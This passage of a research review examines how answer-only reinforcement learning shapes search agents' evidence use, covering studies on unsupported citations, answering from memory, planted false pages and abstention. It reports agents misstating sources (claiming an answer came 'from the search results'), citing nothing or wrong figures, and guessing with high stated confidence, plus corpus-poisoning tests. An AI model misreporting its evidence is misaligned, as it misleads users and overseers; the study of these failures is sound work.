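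A judge given the correct answer, unlike WebGPT's raters, should be harder to persuade to accept a plainly wrong name. But telling the judge to disregard the explanation doesn't remove it from the prompt. Zhang and colleagues compared their judge's verdicts on the evidence with human ones for ten trajectories, but they didn't check its decisions about whether answers matched. A simple precaution would be to have a program extract the exact answer and send it to the judge without the explanation.

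Other training can also reintroduce a reward for persuasion. A developer may mix in tasks scored by a rubric, as OpenAI did for deep research, or later train on human preferences so that responses are pleasant to read. Both rewards depend on the explanation by design. A rubric can reward something hard to fake, such as a specific figure from a specific report, or something that confident prose can satisfy, such as a convincing case for the conclusion. Training on human preferences brings back in full the problem that Wen and colleagues measured, and the short-answer training does nothing to offset it because its reward does not depend on the explanation.

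Finally, a response can mislead a reader even though nothing in training rewarded it for doing so. The agent that guessed "American" had admitted in its thoughts that it was unsure, but in its explanation it named David Ignatius as the journalist without hedging. BrowseComp's format includes a confidence level, but the reward doesn't depend on it, so an agent loses no reward by reporting 95% confidence in a guess.

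OpenAI's tests of deep research include a hint of this reluctance to admit ignorance. On a test for social bias, the model was right 95% of the time on questions with a clear answer, but only 63% of the time on ambiguous questions, where the right answer was "unknown". OpenAI noted that it was much less likely than some other models to say that it didn't know. The outcome reward on browsing tasks can't be the whole cause, because OpenAI saw the same tendency in o1-preview, an earlier reasoning model without deep research's browsing training.

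## Training experiments that reward only the answer

Measuring the same agent before and after training on answers alone is the cleanest way to find out how that training affects its evidence. Three teams have published such comparisons. Each was also testing its own remedy, so the agent trained on answers alone was the baseline that the remedy was meant to beat.

### Fewer supported conditions on BrowseComp

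Zhang and colleagues, whose agents answered the questions about the scenic road and the spy, started with two Qwen3 models, one with 4 billion parameters and one with 30 billion. They first trained each model to imitate 832 successful trajectories from a stronger model, GLM-4.6. They then used reinforcement learning on 2,234 machine-made questions from random walks through a knowledge graph, rewarding only correct answers. In this comparison, "before" refers to the agent trained only by imitation, and "after" to the agent that also went through reinforcement learning.

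The team measured evidence by having a language model split each question into single conditions, such as "the charity raises money for three health organisations". A judge model then checked whether the agent's final response named everything the condition referred to, whether the cited pages supported the condition with those names filled in, and whether the supported conditions were connected to the answer. The team compared the 30-billion-parameter agents only on BrowseComp questions that all of them had solved, so differences in accuracy could not affect the counts.

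| Average per question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pages cited | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| Conditions with everything named | 8.0 | 7.5 |
| Conditions that the cited pages supported | 6.2 | 5.3 |
| Supported conditions linked to the answer | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Conditions in the question | 10.1 | 10.1 |

After outcome-only training, the cited pages supported about 52% of the conditions, down from about 61%. The agent named slightly less, and the cited pages supported a smaller share of what it named (71%, down from 78%).

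These are modest changes on a small sample. The agent after imitation solved 12.2% of BrowseComp's 1,266 questions at this context length, so the comparison can include at most about 154 questions, and the team gives no margin of error. In a human check of 164 conditions, the judge was right 95.1% of the time. All ten trajectories in that check came from the agent after imitation, so it could not have detected whether the judge makes different mistakes on the other agent's responses.

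The counts also depend on what the response cites. An agent that confirmed a clue but left it out of its explanation scores the same as one that never checked the clue. Telling the two apart requires knowing how much the agent searched.

### Shorter searches, and why they are hard to interpret

The average number of tool calls fell at the start of reinforcement learning, rose slightly, and then fell again. Zhang and colleagues attribute the first fall to the agent becoming more efficient, because attempts that ran too long received zero reward. They interpret the later fall as a shift toward shortcuts, with the agent answering from the last few clues in a question and guessing the earlier ones.

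On the scenic road question, the agent trained on answers alone stopped after 21 rounds. Another version, which the team also rewarded for supported conditions, took 41. This second agent identified the charity as the University Hospitals Kingston Foundation and found that one of its hospitals had moved into the former Regiopolis College in 1892. It also found pages about Kingston's fire of 1840 and the bus terminal on John Counter Boulevard. Both agents gave the same correct answer, but the second agent's search shows that a model of the same size could find the evidence missing from the shorter response on the web. The team picked this example by hand and does not show how the agent answered the question before reinforcement learning, so the example illustrates a shortcut but does not show that training caused it.

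Better evidence comes from the team's tests of the agents at 64,000 tokens, the training limit, and at 128,000 tokens.

| Accuracy of the 30-billion-parameter agent | 64k, before | 64k, after | 128k, before | 128k, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 12.2% | 16.0% | 20.5% | 18.9% |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 15.8% | 24.1% | 24.7% | 26.1% |
| xbench-DeepSearch | 43.0% | 51.3% | 54.3% | 52.0% |
| GAIA | 46.0% | 51.1% | 50.8% | 51.1% |

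Accuracy rose on all four benchmarks at the training length, but at the longer length it rose on two and fell on two. The fall on BrowseComp was about 20 questions, or roughly one standard error, which is weak evidence that training made the agent worse there.

More consistently, doubling the limit almost stopped helping after outcome-only training, since an agent that has learned to stop early has little use for a larger budget. Before this training, doubling the limit added 4.8 to 11.3 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. Afterwards, it added 0 to 2.9. The smaller agent's gains also fell, from 6.4 to 10.3 points before training to 0.3 to 1.8 after.

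But giving overlong attempts a reward of zero is enough to encourage agents to stop early, regardless of how this affects their evidence. *CUA-Gym* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer, found a similar effect. Under a fixed step budget, attempts became 33–45% shorter with no loss in task performance, apparently because attempts that finished in time received higher rewards than others in their group. Those agents saved steps mostly in a harmless way, by combining several actions into one.

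In Zhang and colleagues' study, the version with the extra reward for supported conditions trained under the same limit and penalty. Its tool calls also fell at first but then kept rising, and its BrowseComp accuracy at the longer length reached 24.8%. The limit alone therefore doesn't force an agent into short searches. The most plausible explanation is that the limit pushes the agent to save tokens, and under an outcome reward, the agent loses no reward by spending fewer on clues it doesn't need for the answer.

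Other studies conflict on whether agents search less as training goes on. *Self-Assessment Reinforcement Learning for Search-State Awareness in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that two earlier search agents, AutoRefine and ReSeek, issued fewer distinct queries during training. But in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026), tool calls fell under rewards that gave partial credit for overlapping words and stayed high under a reward given only for exact matches. The exact-match reward is the purest outcome reward of the three the study compared, so this result is a direct but small counterexample.

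Fewer searches are not necessarily a bad sign either. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) compared six agents on the same 830 questions. When the agents disagreed, those with the right answer had made 14 fewer search calls on average and retrieved far more of the key evidence. The drop in tool calls in Zhang and colleagues' experiment is worrying only because supported conditions fell too.

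### Better medical answers with more unsupported claims

*MedAgent-R1* (Chen, Zhang and Cai, 2026) found a much larger effect in medicine. Its agent searches clinical guidelines, a medical knowledge graph and abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. The agent then writes a summary of its evidence with numbered citations, followed by an answer. Most of the questions are multiple-choice, in the style of medical exams.

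The team first trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to imitate 38,000 trajectories, keeping only those with correct answers and well-supported claims. The agent had thus practised citing evidence properly before reinforcement learning, which used 12,000 other questions and rewarded only correct answers. The team repeated the experiment with a 14-billion-parameter model.

| | 7B, before | 7B, after | 14B, before | 14B, after |
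|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 69.6% | 74.6% | 73.5% | 77.8% |
| Unsupported claims | 16.5% | 31.8% | 15.2% | 30.5% |
| Match with physicians' list of evidence (0–100) | 65.1 | 58.7 | 66.8 | 59.5 |

A claim counts as unsupported if it has no citation or if none of its cited passages supports it. GPT-5.5 made these judgments on 800 questions. For the last row, three physicians listed the claims a good summary should contain, and a summary scores high if it covers the list and adds little else.

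Reinforcement learning did more than undo the imitation stage. When the team gave the original 7-billion-parameter model retrieved passages and asked for citations, 17.7% of its claims were unsupported. Outcome-only training raised the agent's rate well above that. In a separate run, the team added small rewards for relevant retrieval and for using few searches, but none for supported claims, and 28.5% of claims were unsupported.

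Chen and colleagues call the problem citation fabrication, a label that covers two different faults. Their main example concerns a 62-year-old man with newly diagnosed diabetes and a past heart attack. The agent retrieved one guideline and correctly recommended metformin with empagliflozin, but then wrote that drugs like empagliflozin had reduced major cardiovascular events by 38% in a well-known trial. The true reduction was 14%, and 38% was the reduction in cardiovascular deaths. The agent cited nothing for this sentence or the next one, about kidney function. A false citation would be more deceptive than a missing one, which a reader can notice without opening any page.

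The combined rate doesn't show which fault grew more. Some of the unsupported claims must have carried citations, because every model in the comparison cited something for at least 72% of its claims. Two physicians reviewed 300 cited claims and agreed with GPT-5.5 on 91.3% of them. Where they disagreed, GPT-5.5 was usually stricter, for instance when a claim needed one easy medical inference from the passage.

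A developer could easily miss this change. GPT-5.5 also scored each response from 0 to 5 on five qualities, and the average rose from 3.42 to 3.65 during outcome-only training. Factual support fell from 3.25 to 2.82, but gains in correctness and consistency more than offset the fall. On open-ended patient consultations, the accuracy score rose by 9.5 points while the safety score hardly changed.

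### A test for answers from memory

Chen and colleagues think the agent learned to answer from parametric memory and write the justification afterwards. To test this, they replaced every retrieved passage with one retrieved for a different, randomly chosen question, leaving the format and number of passages unchanged. In another condition, they replaced the passages with a note that the search had found nothing. An agent that gets its answers from the passages should do much worse in both cases.

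| Accuracy | Normal passages | Passages for another question | No passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.6% | 61.3% | 57.9% |
| After training on answers alone | 74.6% | 69.4% | 67.8% |
| After training that also rewarded supported claims | 75.1% | 58.5% | 54.6% |

When given irrelevant passages, the agent rewarded only for answers lost 5 points, while the agent also rewarded for supported claims lost 17. A passage about another question rarely contains the answer, so nearly all of the 69.4% must come from memory, with some guessing among a few options.

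The agent trained on answers alone did as well with useless passages as the starting agent did with the right ones. This training added about 5 points when the passages were right and about 8 when they were useless, so the agent mostly learned to answer these questions without evidence.

The test shows that the agent could answer without the passages, but not that it ignored good ones. An agent might read its evidence carefully and fall back on memory only when the evidence is useless. The 17-point loss is also an imperfect measure of careful reading. The agent with that loss scored below the starting agent on irrelevant passages. It probably retained most of its medical knowledge, so the irrelevant text may have misled it or made it less likely to use that knowledge. Chen and colleagues say that their method can enforce support for claims but cannot ensure that the evidence influenced the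 decision.

The team describes the test as covering 800 questions, but the accuracies with normal passages are identical to the averages over the four full benchmarks, and two of them are not possible scores on 800 questions. The other two columns do fit 800 questions. The sample takes 200 questions from each benchmark, so its averages should be close to the full-benchmark averages, but a score on 800 questions has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The difference between the starting agent's 8-point loss and the 5-point loss after outcome-only training is therefore uncertain, but the difference between losses of 5 and 17 points is large enough to be reliable. The comparison between 61.3% and 69.4% is also reliable, because both come from the same 800 questions.

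An agent that can answer without evidence may also abstain less often when it has none. In *EchoSpec* (2026), training on exact matches cut abstention from 47% to below 15% on questions whose supporting evidence the researchers had deleted.

### Ungrounded reasoning in agents that are already trained

In *SOAR*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for the same fault in agents that answer factual questions from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The best known of these agents, Search-R1, comes from a published method that trains small models to search by rewarding exact-match answers. When asked where the Louisiana Purchase was signed in 1803, Search-R1 retrieved three passages about the treaty, none of which named the place. It wrote that it knew "from the search results" that the signing took place in Paris. The answer was correct, but the agent misstated where it came from.

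GPT-5.6 Sol judged whether each agent's reasoning or answer depended on the information it had been working from. It found ungrounded reasoning in 16.0% of Search-R1's cases, 13.4% of IKEA's and 11.1% of AutoRefine's. IKEA's training is meant to balance recall against searching, and AutoRefine's adds a reward for useful retrieval. The team's own method, SOAR, reduced the rate to about 4%. For every search query, the SOAR agent also writes down what it remembers, then sees these recalled facts beside the retrieved passages. Before answering, it states which of the two it is relying on, and it earns a small extra reward if its answer matches that source.

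Most of the ungrounded reasoning occurred with wrong answers. Search-R1's rate was 24.1% among wrong answers and 7.6% among correct ones, compared with 6.9% and 1.3% for SOAR. When Huang and colleagues kept SOAR's format but removed the extra reward, the overall rate was 6.75%, so most of the improvement came from writing the two sources down separately.

This is weaker evidence about training than a before-and-after comparison would be. Huang and colleagues measured only trained agents, so Search-R1's 16% could be higher or lower than the rate of the model it started from. The agents also use different formats, and their rewards differ in more than the part that checks the answer.

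The comparison may also favour SOAR. The judge is told to check whether the reasoning depends on facts in the information block, which in SOAR's format includes facts the agent recalled. If the judge saw the whole block, an answer from memory could count as grounded for SOAR but not for Search-R1. Human checkers agreed with 197 of 200 judgments, but they applied the same criteria, so their agreement doesn't rule out this possible bias.

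In one experiment, Huang and colleagues varied the training data. They chose questions that the model could answer from memory, 5% of the training set, and replaced the correct passages with misleading ones. Training on this altered set raised Search-R1's rate of ungrounded reasoning from 16.1% to 18.2%, and SOAR's only from 4.1% to 4.4%. The change is small but in the direction the memory explanation predicts, since an agent earned more reward on those questions if it ignored the passages.

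*Beyond Correctness* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason not to infer evidence use from accuracy. Xu and colleagues had a judge model assess whether an agent's thinking after each search made proper use of the retrieved text. Two published versions of Search-R1 had almost the same accuracy on a set of real search queries, 48.0% and 48.8%, but the first used the retrieved text properly 68.5% of the time and the second only 24.1%. In both versions, more than 90% of the searches followed sensibly from the preceding thought, so the problem was how the agents used the results. Xu and colleagues also tested only trained agents.

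### When answering from memory earns more than searching

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents*, provide the missing starting point for Search-R1, along with a formula for when GRPO favours finding evidence. Suppose that an agent makes $n$ attempts at a question, and that in a fraction $p$ of them it retrieves a passage containing the answer. Let $\Delta$ be the accuracy of those attempts minus the accuracy of the rest, and let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the rewards. The attempts that found evidence have an average reward $(1-p)\Delta$ above the group's mean, and there are $np$ of them, so their advantages add up to

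$$\sum_{\text{found evidence}} A_i = \frac{n\,p\,(1-p)}{\sigma}\,\Delta$$

Suppose four of eight attempts find the evidence, and three of those four answer correctly. If only one of the other four gets the answer right, $\Delta$ is 0.5 and the advantages of the four that found evidence add up to +2. If three of the other four answer correctly from memory, $\Delta$ is 0 and the total is 0. If all four do, the total is about −1.5, and training discourages the attempts that found the evidence. As Liu and colleagues point out, these totals don't determine what happens to each token. But they explain how a reward based only on the answer can discourage an agent from finding evidence. This can happen when the model can often answer a question without looking, or when it often misreads the evidence.

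The team trained a 3-billion-parameter model with the Search-R1 recipe and counted a correct answer as supported if its text appeared in a retrieved passage. The supported share of correct answers fell from 88.3% to 71.8% on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several linked facts, and from 84.0% to 42.9% on Bamboogle, a similar set. The abstract leads with the Bamboogle figure, but that figure is less reliable because Bamboogle has only 125 questions, of which the trained model answered 35 exactly right. MuSiQue has more than 2,400 questions.

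Across all seven test sets, however, the average share of correct answers that were supported rose slightly, from 75.0% to 76.9%. Among the before-and-after comparisons, this comes closest to a contrary result, even though the team reporting it was promoting a remedy. The measure has the advantage of not needing a judge model, but it is generous, because a passage that mentions "Paris" in passing would count as evidence for where a treaty was signed. The model also became far more accurate, so the share of all questions with a correct and supported answer rose from 23.8% to 30.2%. Outcome-only training doesn't always make correct answers less grounded, even for a small model with a simple search tool.

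The formula also suggests that the medical result will not carry over fully to BrowseComp-style questions. A medical exam question offers a few options and asks about facts that appear in many textbooks. An obscure fact at the end of a long chain is much harder to recall. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* compares agents on 366 questions where some retrieved the key evidence and others did not. Those that retrieved it were right 73.8% of the time, and the others 2.2% of the time. On such questions an agent can rarely skip the search altogether, but it can still skip clues it doesn't need for the answer, which is the kind of loss Zhang and colleagues measured.

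None of these training experiments used a model with more than 30 billion parameters. Larger models remember more, so answering from memory may be rewarded more often. They may also be better at finding and reading evidence, which would widen the gap $\Delta$ and have the opposite effect.

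## Tests that change the evidence the agent can find

In an ordinary corpus, the first page an agent finds that states an answer is usually right, so accuracy alone can't distinguish an agent that stops there from one that checks further. Researchers can tell them apart by altering the corpus, for instance by adding false pages or deleting the page that settles the question, and seeing how each agent's answers change.

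### Copies of a false claim

The most detailed study of this kind is *EchoSpec*, from Tsinghua University. Its agents search the Wikipedia corpus that Search-R1 trained on, split into 21 million passages. An agent can search up to four times per question, and each search returns three passages. Each of the 1,114 questions requires several linked facts and has one primary passage that states the answer. The team used a language model to write short passages that assert a plausible wrong answer without support. They added one, three or eight paraphrased copies to the corpus and left the primary passage in place.

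One question asks when the person who employed William Flannery as an architect entered the publishing business. Flannery's Wikipedia article names William Randolph Hearst, and Hearst's article gives the year as 1887. The eight copies gave it as 1890. Search-R1 searched once for Flannery, received three of those copies, and answered 1890 without looking up Hearst.

The study measures deference, the share of an agent's previously correct answers that switch to the false answer. A single copy overturned 29–48% of correct answers in the main comparison. Eight copies overturned 58–73% across all the untrained models and published search agents. Larger models did no better, with deference at 63% for a 32-billion-parameter model and 61% for a 7-billion-parameter one.

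The team also added eight copies of the same text with the right answer filled in, and accuracy rose from 17–26% to 48–57%. With either kind of copy, Search-R1 made about 1.9 searches per question instead of 2.5. Stopping at the first stated answer works well when the copies are true, but the agent can tell little from the wording about whether they are.

### How much of this comes from training

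Most of the deference was there before the agents learned to search by reinforcement learning. At eight copies, Search-R1 deferred on 66% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, four to five points more than the model it started from. The study's main results show a wider gap, 69.1% against 58.8%. Both comparisons use small samples, since the starting model answered only about 200 questions correctly on the original corpus and Search-R1 about 300. Gaps of five and ten points are therefore roughly one and two standard errors.

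The team also trained three models itself, using exact-match rewards and the ordinary corpus. The table gives results before and after this training. The last two columns cover all questions, not only those the agent had answered correctly.

| Model | Deference, one copy | Deference, eight copies | Found primary passage, eight copies | Correct, eight copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 40.7% → 42.7% | 62.5% → 71.5% | 5.1% → 11.6% | 2.8% → 5.3% |
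| Qwen2.5, 7B | 41.9% → 35.2% | 58.8% → 67.7% | 7.1% → 15.9% | 5.5% → 8.1% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 37.3% → 33.8% | 70.0% → 66.7% | 10.8% → 17.6% | 3.8% → 9.8% |

With eight copies, deference rose after training in two models and fell slightly in the third. With one copy, it fell in two of the three. *EchoSpec* concludes that reinforcement learning amplifies deference, but these figures support that only for the Qwen models when they face many copies. Rewarding only the answer did improve search in all three models. After training, they found the primary passage more often and gave more correct answers despite the copies, although they still searched poorly.

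### Finding the evidence and weighing it

An agent can defer to the copies because it never sees the primary passage, or because it sees the passage and believes the copies anyway. The team separated these cases for questions each agent had answered correctly on the original corpus.

| Qwen2.5, 7B | Found primary passage, eight copies | Deference if found, one copy | Deference if found, eight copies | Deference if missed, eight copies |
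|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.1% | 39.2% | 30.8% | 69.7% |
| After exact-match training | 31.2% | 27.0% | 33.7% | 81.9% |

With the untrained model, eight copies outweighed the primary passage no more often than one copy did, and with the trained model only slightly more often. This suggests that the agents were not simply counting pages. The number of copies mattered mainly because they crowded the primary passage out of the search results. Each search returns only three passages, so eight copies can fill the first page of results, and an agent that takes its answer from them has no reason to search again.

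The same figures help explain training's mixed effect. The trained agent found the passage more often, which reduced deference, but when it missed the passage it deferred more, probably because it had almost stopped abstaining. If it had found the passage only as often as the untrained model did, its overall deference rate would have been about 72% instead of 67%.

Finding the passage doesn't solve the whole problem, since the agents deferred in about a third of the cases where they found it. The cases where they found it may also be easier than the rest, because the agent, not the researcher, determined which attempts found the passage.

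A better check is to make the agent search more. Allowing Search-R1 eight searches instead of four changed little, because it still stopped after about two. The team then required at least three searches and hid passages the agent had already seen. Search-R1 found the primary passage on 29.5% of all questions, compared with 14.0% when repeats were hidden but there was no minimum number of searches. Deference fell only from 64.4% to 55.5%.

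In some of the extra searches, the agent only looked for support for the false answer. When asked who wrote a song called "The Story", Search-R1 read copies naming Tim Hanseroth, searched for "Tim Hanseroth", found that he was a songwriter for the song's singer, and gave his name. The right answer was his twin, Phil Hanseroth, which a search for the song itself would have shown.

### Abstention when the evidence is gone

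In another version of the corpus, the team hid the primary passage and related passages containing the answer, then checked that the search tool no longer returned any of them. The agent's instructions allowed it to abstain. Within 100 steps of exact-match training, abstention fell from 47% to between 3% and 14% in three runs with the 7-billion-parameter model.

This is the study's clearest effect of training on answers alone, but the untrained model was not especially good at noticing missing evidence. All the models in this comparison abstained only 5 to 10 percentage points more often when the evidence was missing than when it was available. Most of the 47% was therefore a general reluctance to answer, and training removed that reluctance along with any useful caution it contained.

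The published Search-R1 abstained on only 0.2% of the questions with deleted evidence under its usual instructions, which offer no option to abstain, but on 36.6% under instructions that allowed it. The team's own exact-match agent, which had this option throughout training, abstained on 1.4%. A likely explanation is that training can discourage only what the model does. Search-R1 rarely abstained during training, so it rarely received a below-average reward for abstaining.

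### How large a penalty makes abstention worthwhile

An exact-match reward favours even an unlikely guess over abstaining, but a penalty for wrong answers can change this. Suppose that a wrong answer costs $\lambda$, a right answer earns 1 and abstaining earns 0. If the agent's answer has probability $p$ of being right, its expected reward for answering is

$$p \cdot 1 + (1-p)(-\lambda) = p(1+\lambda) - \lambda$$

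This exceeds the 0 for abstaining only if

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

An exact-match reward has $\lambda = 0$, so the threshold is 0. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the value *EchoSpec* uses, the threshold is $0.1/1.1$, or about 9%. An agent with a 5% chance of being right would expect $0.05 - 0.095 = -0.045$ from guessing and should abstain. At a 20% chance it would expect $0.20 - 0.08 = +0.12$ and should answer. A developer who wants answers only when they are more likely right than wrong needs $\lambda = 1$.

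The rule describes which choice the reward favours, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent can estimate $p$, and GRPO can undo the rule during training. Suppose an agent attempts a question eight times, abstaining twice and answering wrongly six times. The mean reward is $-0.75\lambda$ and the standard deviation is about $0.43\lambda$. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels $\lambda$, so each abstention has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong answer about −0.58, whether the penalty is 0.1 or 10. With $\lambda = 0.1$, agents trained this way soon abstained on 61–79% of questions that did have an answer in the corpus. Subtracting the mean without dividing, as WebSailor-V2 does, keeps the penalty at its intended size.

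### Training on altered corpora

*EchoSpec* is also the name of the team's training method. First, a 32-billion-parameter model answered questions on altered corpora using a note that listed the articles leading to the primary passage. The team kept 3,582 successful attempts, removed the note, and trained smaller models to imitate them. It then used reinforcement learning on corpora with true copies, false copies, and edited or deleted primary passages. The true and false copies differed only in the answer, so an agent could not do well by learning to distrust a style of writing.

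The reward for each attempt was:

- 1 for a correct answer with the primary passage retrieved, or for abstaining when the evidence was missing
- 0.25 for a correct answer without the primary passage
- 0 for abstaining when the evidence was available
- −0.1 for anything else

The team also added up to 0.45 for retrieving the primary passage and the articles leading to it. The agent gets this bonus whether it answers or abstains, so the bonus doesn't change the answering threshold. The threshold does depend on whether the agent has found the primary passage. It is 9% with the passage and $0.1/0.35$, or about 29%, without it, because a correct answer without the passage earns only 0.25.

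| Qwen2.5, 7B | Deference, eight copies | Found primary passage, eight copies | Correct, eight copies | Abstained, evidence deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 58.8% | 7.1% | 5.5% | 49.2% |
| Exact-match training | 67.7% | 15.9% | 8.1% | 1.4% |
| Imitation stage only | 47.2% | 21.0% | 13.9% | 33.1% |
| Full method | 28.9% | 25.8% | 16.7% | 37.6% |

In the Flannery example, the agent trained with this method then searched for Hearst and found the right year. With eight copies, it answered more questions correctly than the forced version of Search-R1 (16.7% against 11.0%), even though it found the primary passage slightly less often. The method therefore seems to have improved how agents use evidence as well as how they find it.

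Across three models, deference was still 29–31% with the method, and the 7-billion-parameter agent still missed the primary passage on about three-quarters of questions. It abstained on 27.8% of questions even when the evidence was available. Deference was 19.0% on the test set whose copies came from the same language model as the training copies, but 38.8% on the set whose copies came from a different model. The two sets also had different questions, so unfamiliar wording may explain only part of that gap.

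The team removed parts of the method one at a time. Without the imitation stage, deference was 69.4%. Giving full reward for correct answers without the primary passage hardly changed deference, and neither did removing the retrieval bonus or the penalty for wrong answers. Removing the penalty did lower abstention, to 20.6%. These were mostly single runs, and none removed all the extra rewards together. Still, they suggest that good examples and a training corpus containing false copies did more to reduce deference than the explicit reward for finding evidence. When the corpus contains false copies, even a reward for the answer alone gives an agent some reason not to trust the first claim it reads.

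### Paying agents to abstain

Another way to discourage guessing is to reward abstention. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to search Wikipedia with various rewards for declining to answer. With no such reward, their agents abstained on less than 2% of questions. Mixing unanswerable questions into the training did not reliably help. When these made up 30% of the training set, an agent that had first imitated good examples abstained on 1.8% of test questions, while one trained from scratch abstained on 52.2%.

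A fixed reward for abstention was just as hard to control. If abstaining earns 0.05 and a wrong answer earns 0, an agent should abstain only when its chance of being right is below 5%. Yet an agent trained from scratch with this reward abstained 99.9% of the time and answered nothing correctly. GRPO's division by the standard deviation may explain this. In a group of sixteen attempts with fifteen wrong answers and one abstention, the abstention has an advantage of about +3.9, however small its reward is. A weak model produces many such groups, so it can quickly learn to abstain on everything.

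The team's remedy, AWA-RL, first measures how often an earlier version of the agent answers each training question correctly. If that success rate is $p$, abstaining earns a reward of $1 - p^{\gamma}$, where the developer chooses $\gamma$. With the team's preferred value of 0.2, abstaining earns 0.45 on a question with 5% success and 0.13 on one with 50%. Answering and abstaining break even at a success rate of about 25%. The method also raises the reward when the agent abstains less often than expected and lowers it when the agent abstains more often.

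With this reward, the agent abstained on 19.2% of questions. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 55.9% to 66.2%, while the share of all questions it answered correctly fell only from 55.2% to 52.9%. Most of the answers it withheld would therefore have been wrong.

The released AWA-RL model did not show this caution in the tests in *EchoSpec*, where it never abstained on the questions with deleted evidence. The tests limited it to four searches, whereas its training had allowed up to twenty rounds, and on one of the two test sets it attempted a fifth search in 59.6% of cases. But even with eight searches it abstained less than 1% of the time, so the limit doesn't fully explain the result. Its caution may have depended on the search conditions used in training.

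### A planted wrong guess

Misleading claims can come from the agent itself as well as from false pages. It may start with a wrong answer and search for a source to support it, as the agent in the spy question did with "American". Testing for this on the live web is difficult because search results change and nobody knows exactly which pages contain the evidence.

*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) pairs 830 BrowseComp questions with a fixed collection of 100,195 web documents. The team gave OpenAI's o3 each question with its answer and asked for pages supporting every clue. Fourteen student annotators then spent over 400 hours checking these pages and looking for missing evidence. To make the search harder, the team had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler queries, then added pages that a web search returned for them. On average, each question has 6.1 evidence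 documents, 2.9 of which contain the answer, and about 76 distracting documents.

With the same keyword search tool, a 32-billion-parameter Search-R1 model answered 3.86% of the benchmark's questions correctly, and GPT-5 answered 55.9%. Much of what is known about outcome training and altered evidence, including the Search-R1 results, comes from agents that can barely do BrowseComp-style tasks.

Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, used this collection to test released models on their own mistakes. They recorded a wrong answer that each model gave without evidence, then placed it in the conversation before asking again. In the first experiment, the models could not search but received passages from all the evidence documents, including the correct answer, with or without the earlier guess. The table shows how much the guess changed accuracy.

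| Model | Guess stated confidently by the assistant | User insists on the guess |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 0.0 points | −3.5 points |
| Gemma 4 | −1.1 points | −2.4 points |
| gpt-oss-120b | −2.0 points | −12.6 points |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | −16.1 points | −32.9 points |

Three of the models almost always abandoned a confident guess once they were shown the answer, but Nemotron often kept its guess. When the user insisted, gpt-oss lost accuracy more by abstaining than by agreeing. In the same experiment with related passages that lacked the answer, models that committed to an answer after a confident guess repeated the guess 82% of the time. As with the false copies, wrong answers persisted mainly when the deciding evidence was missing.

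A second experiment let Qwen3.5 and Nemotron search. Even when the team put a page containing the answer at the top of the first results, the agents opened a decisive source in only 36–46% of attempts. Giving them the decisive passage instead of an uninformative one raised accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 for Nemotron. But in 19 of 51 attempts, Nemotron had the decisive passage from the start, kept searching until it reached the 20-round limit, and returned no answer.

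This experiment covered only 25 questions for one agent and 26 for the other, and no person independently checked the passages or the grading. It also compared only finished models, not versions from before reinforcement learning, so it can't show whether outcome rewards make a wrong first guess harder to correct. It shows that an agent can fail separately at retrieving a page, opening it, accepting its claims and finishing with an answer.

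### Evidence that must be pieced together

In both the copy tests and the guess tests, some passage contained the answer. *DRNOISE* (2026) tests a harder case, in which the agent has to work out the answer from records. In one of its 100 tasks, the agent must find the supplier that held a valid safety certificate on a certain date and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. Two separate sets of records, including certificate expiry dates and delivery logs, lead to the right supplier, but no document names it as the answer. The researchers then add one ordinary-looking trade article that names another supplier.

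This single document cut GPT-5.4's accuracy from 81.7% to 15.7% and DeepSeek V4 Flash's from 88.7% to 1.0%. The agents searched less when the false article was available, but they also often retrieved truthful records and still gave the false answer, so finding evidence was only part of the difficulty for these stronger agents. A passage that states "1887" directly contradicts a false "1890", but a delivery log contradicts the trade article only after the agent combines it with other records. The Wikipedia tests' conclusion that agents fail mainly at finding evidence may therefore hold only when the evidence states the answer outright.

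Long reports are vulnerable too. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, introduced one misleading document into the work of several research agents, including Gemini Deep Research. The average share of reports endorsing its false conclusion rose from 0% to 54.7%.

### From artificial corpora to the open web

These tests can show cause because the two corpora differ only in the pages the researcher plants in one of them. If an agent answers correctly with the original corpus but repeats the planted claim with the altered one, far more often than chance variation would explain, the planted pages caused the change. Counting citations on the live web cannot establish this as directly.

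But the size of the effect depends on test conditions that differ from those on the web. Eight copies are enough to fill the results when a search returns three passages, but would leave room for other pages in a list of ten. The copies in the Wikipedia tests also answer the whole question in one sentence, including the links between facts that an agent would normally have to find. Few real pages do this for an obscure BrowseComp question, though many do for a popular rumour. Real facts also often have several good sources, which are harder to crowd out than a single primary passage.

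The open web is harder in other ways. Publishers compete for high rankings, and some deliberately mislead, so false pages may be easier to find than true ones. The web is also far larger than BrowseComp-Plus, whose documents all come from searches related to its own questions. *CORE* (2026) tests agents on a version of the benchmark that uses about 553 million documents from a corpus built independently of it. This makes the document collection much less artificial, but the version keeps only questions for which the corpus supports every step, so agents still can't learn from it what to do when the evidence doesn't exist.

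A deference rate of 60% therefore does not mean that an agent will be wrong on 60% of real questions where false copies exist. Estimating the real error rate would require knowing how often one false claim dominates real search results, and whether deployed assistants mistake its repetition for independent confirmation.

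## Audits of trajectories whose final answer was correct

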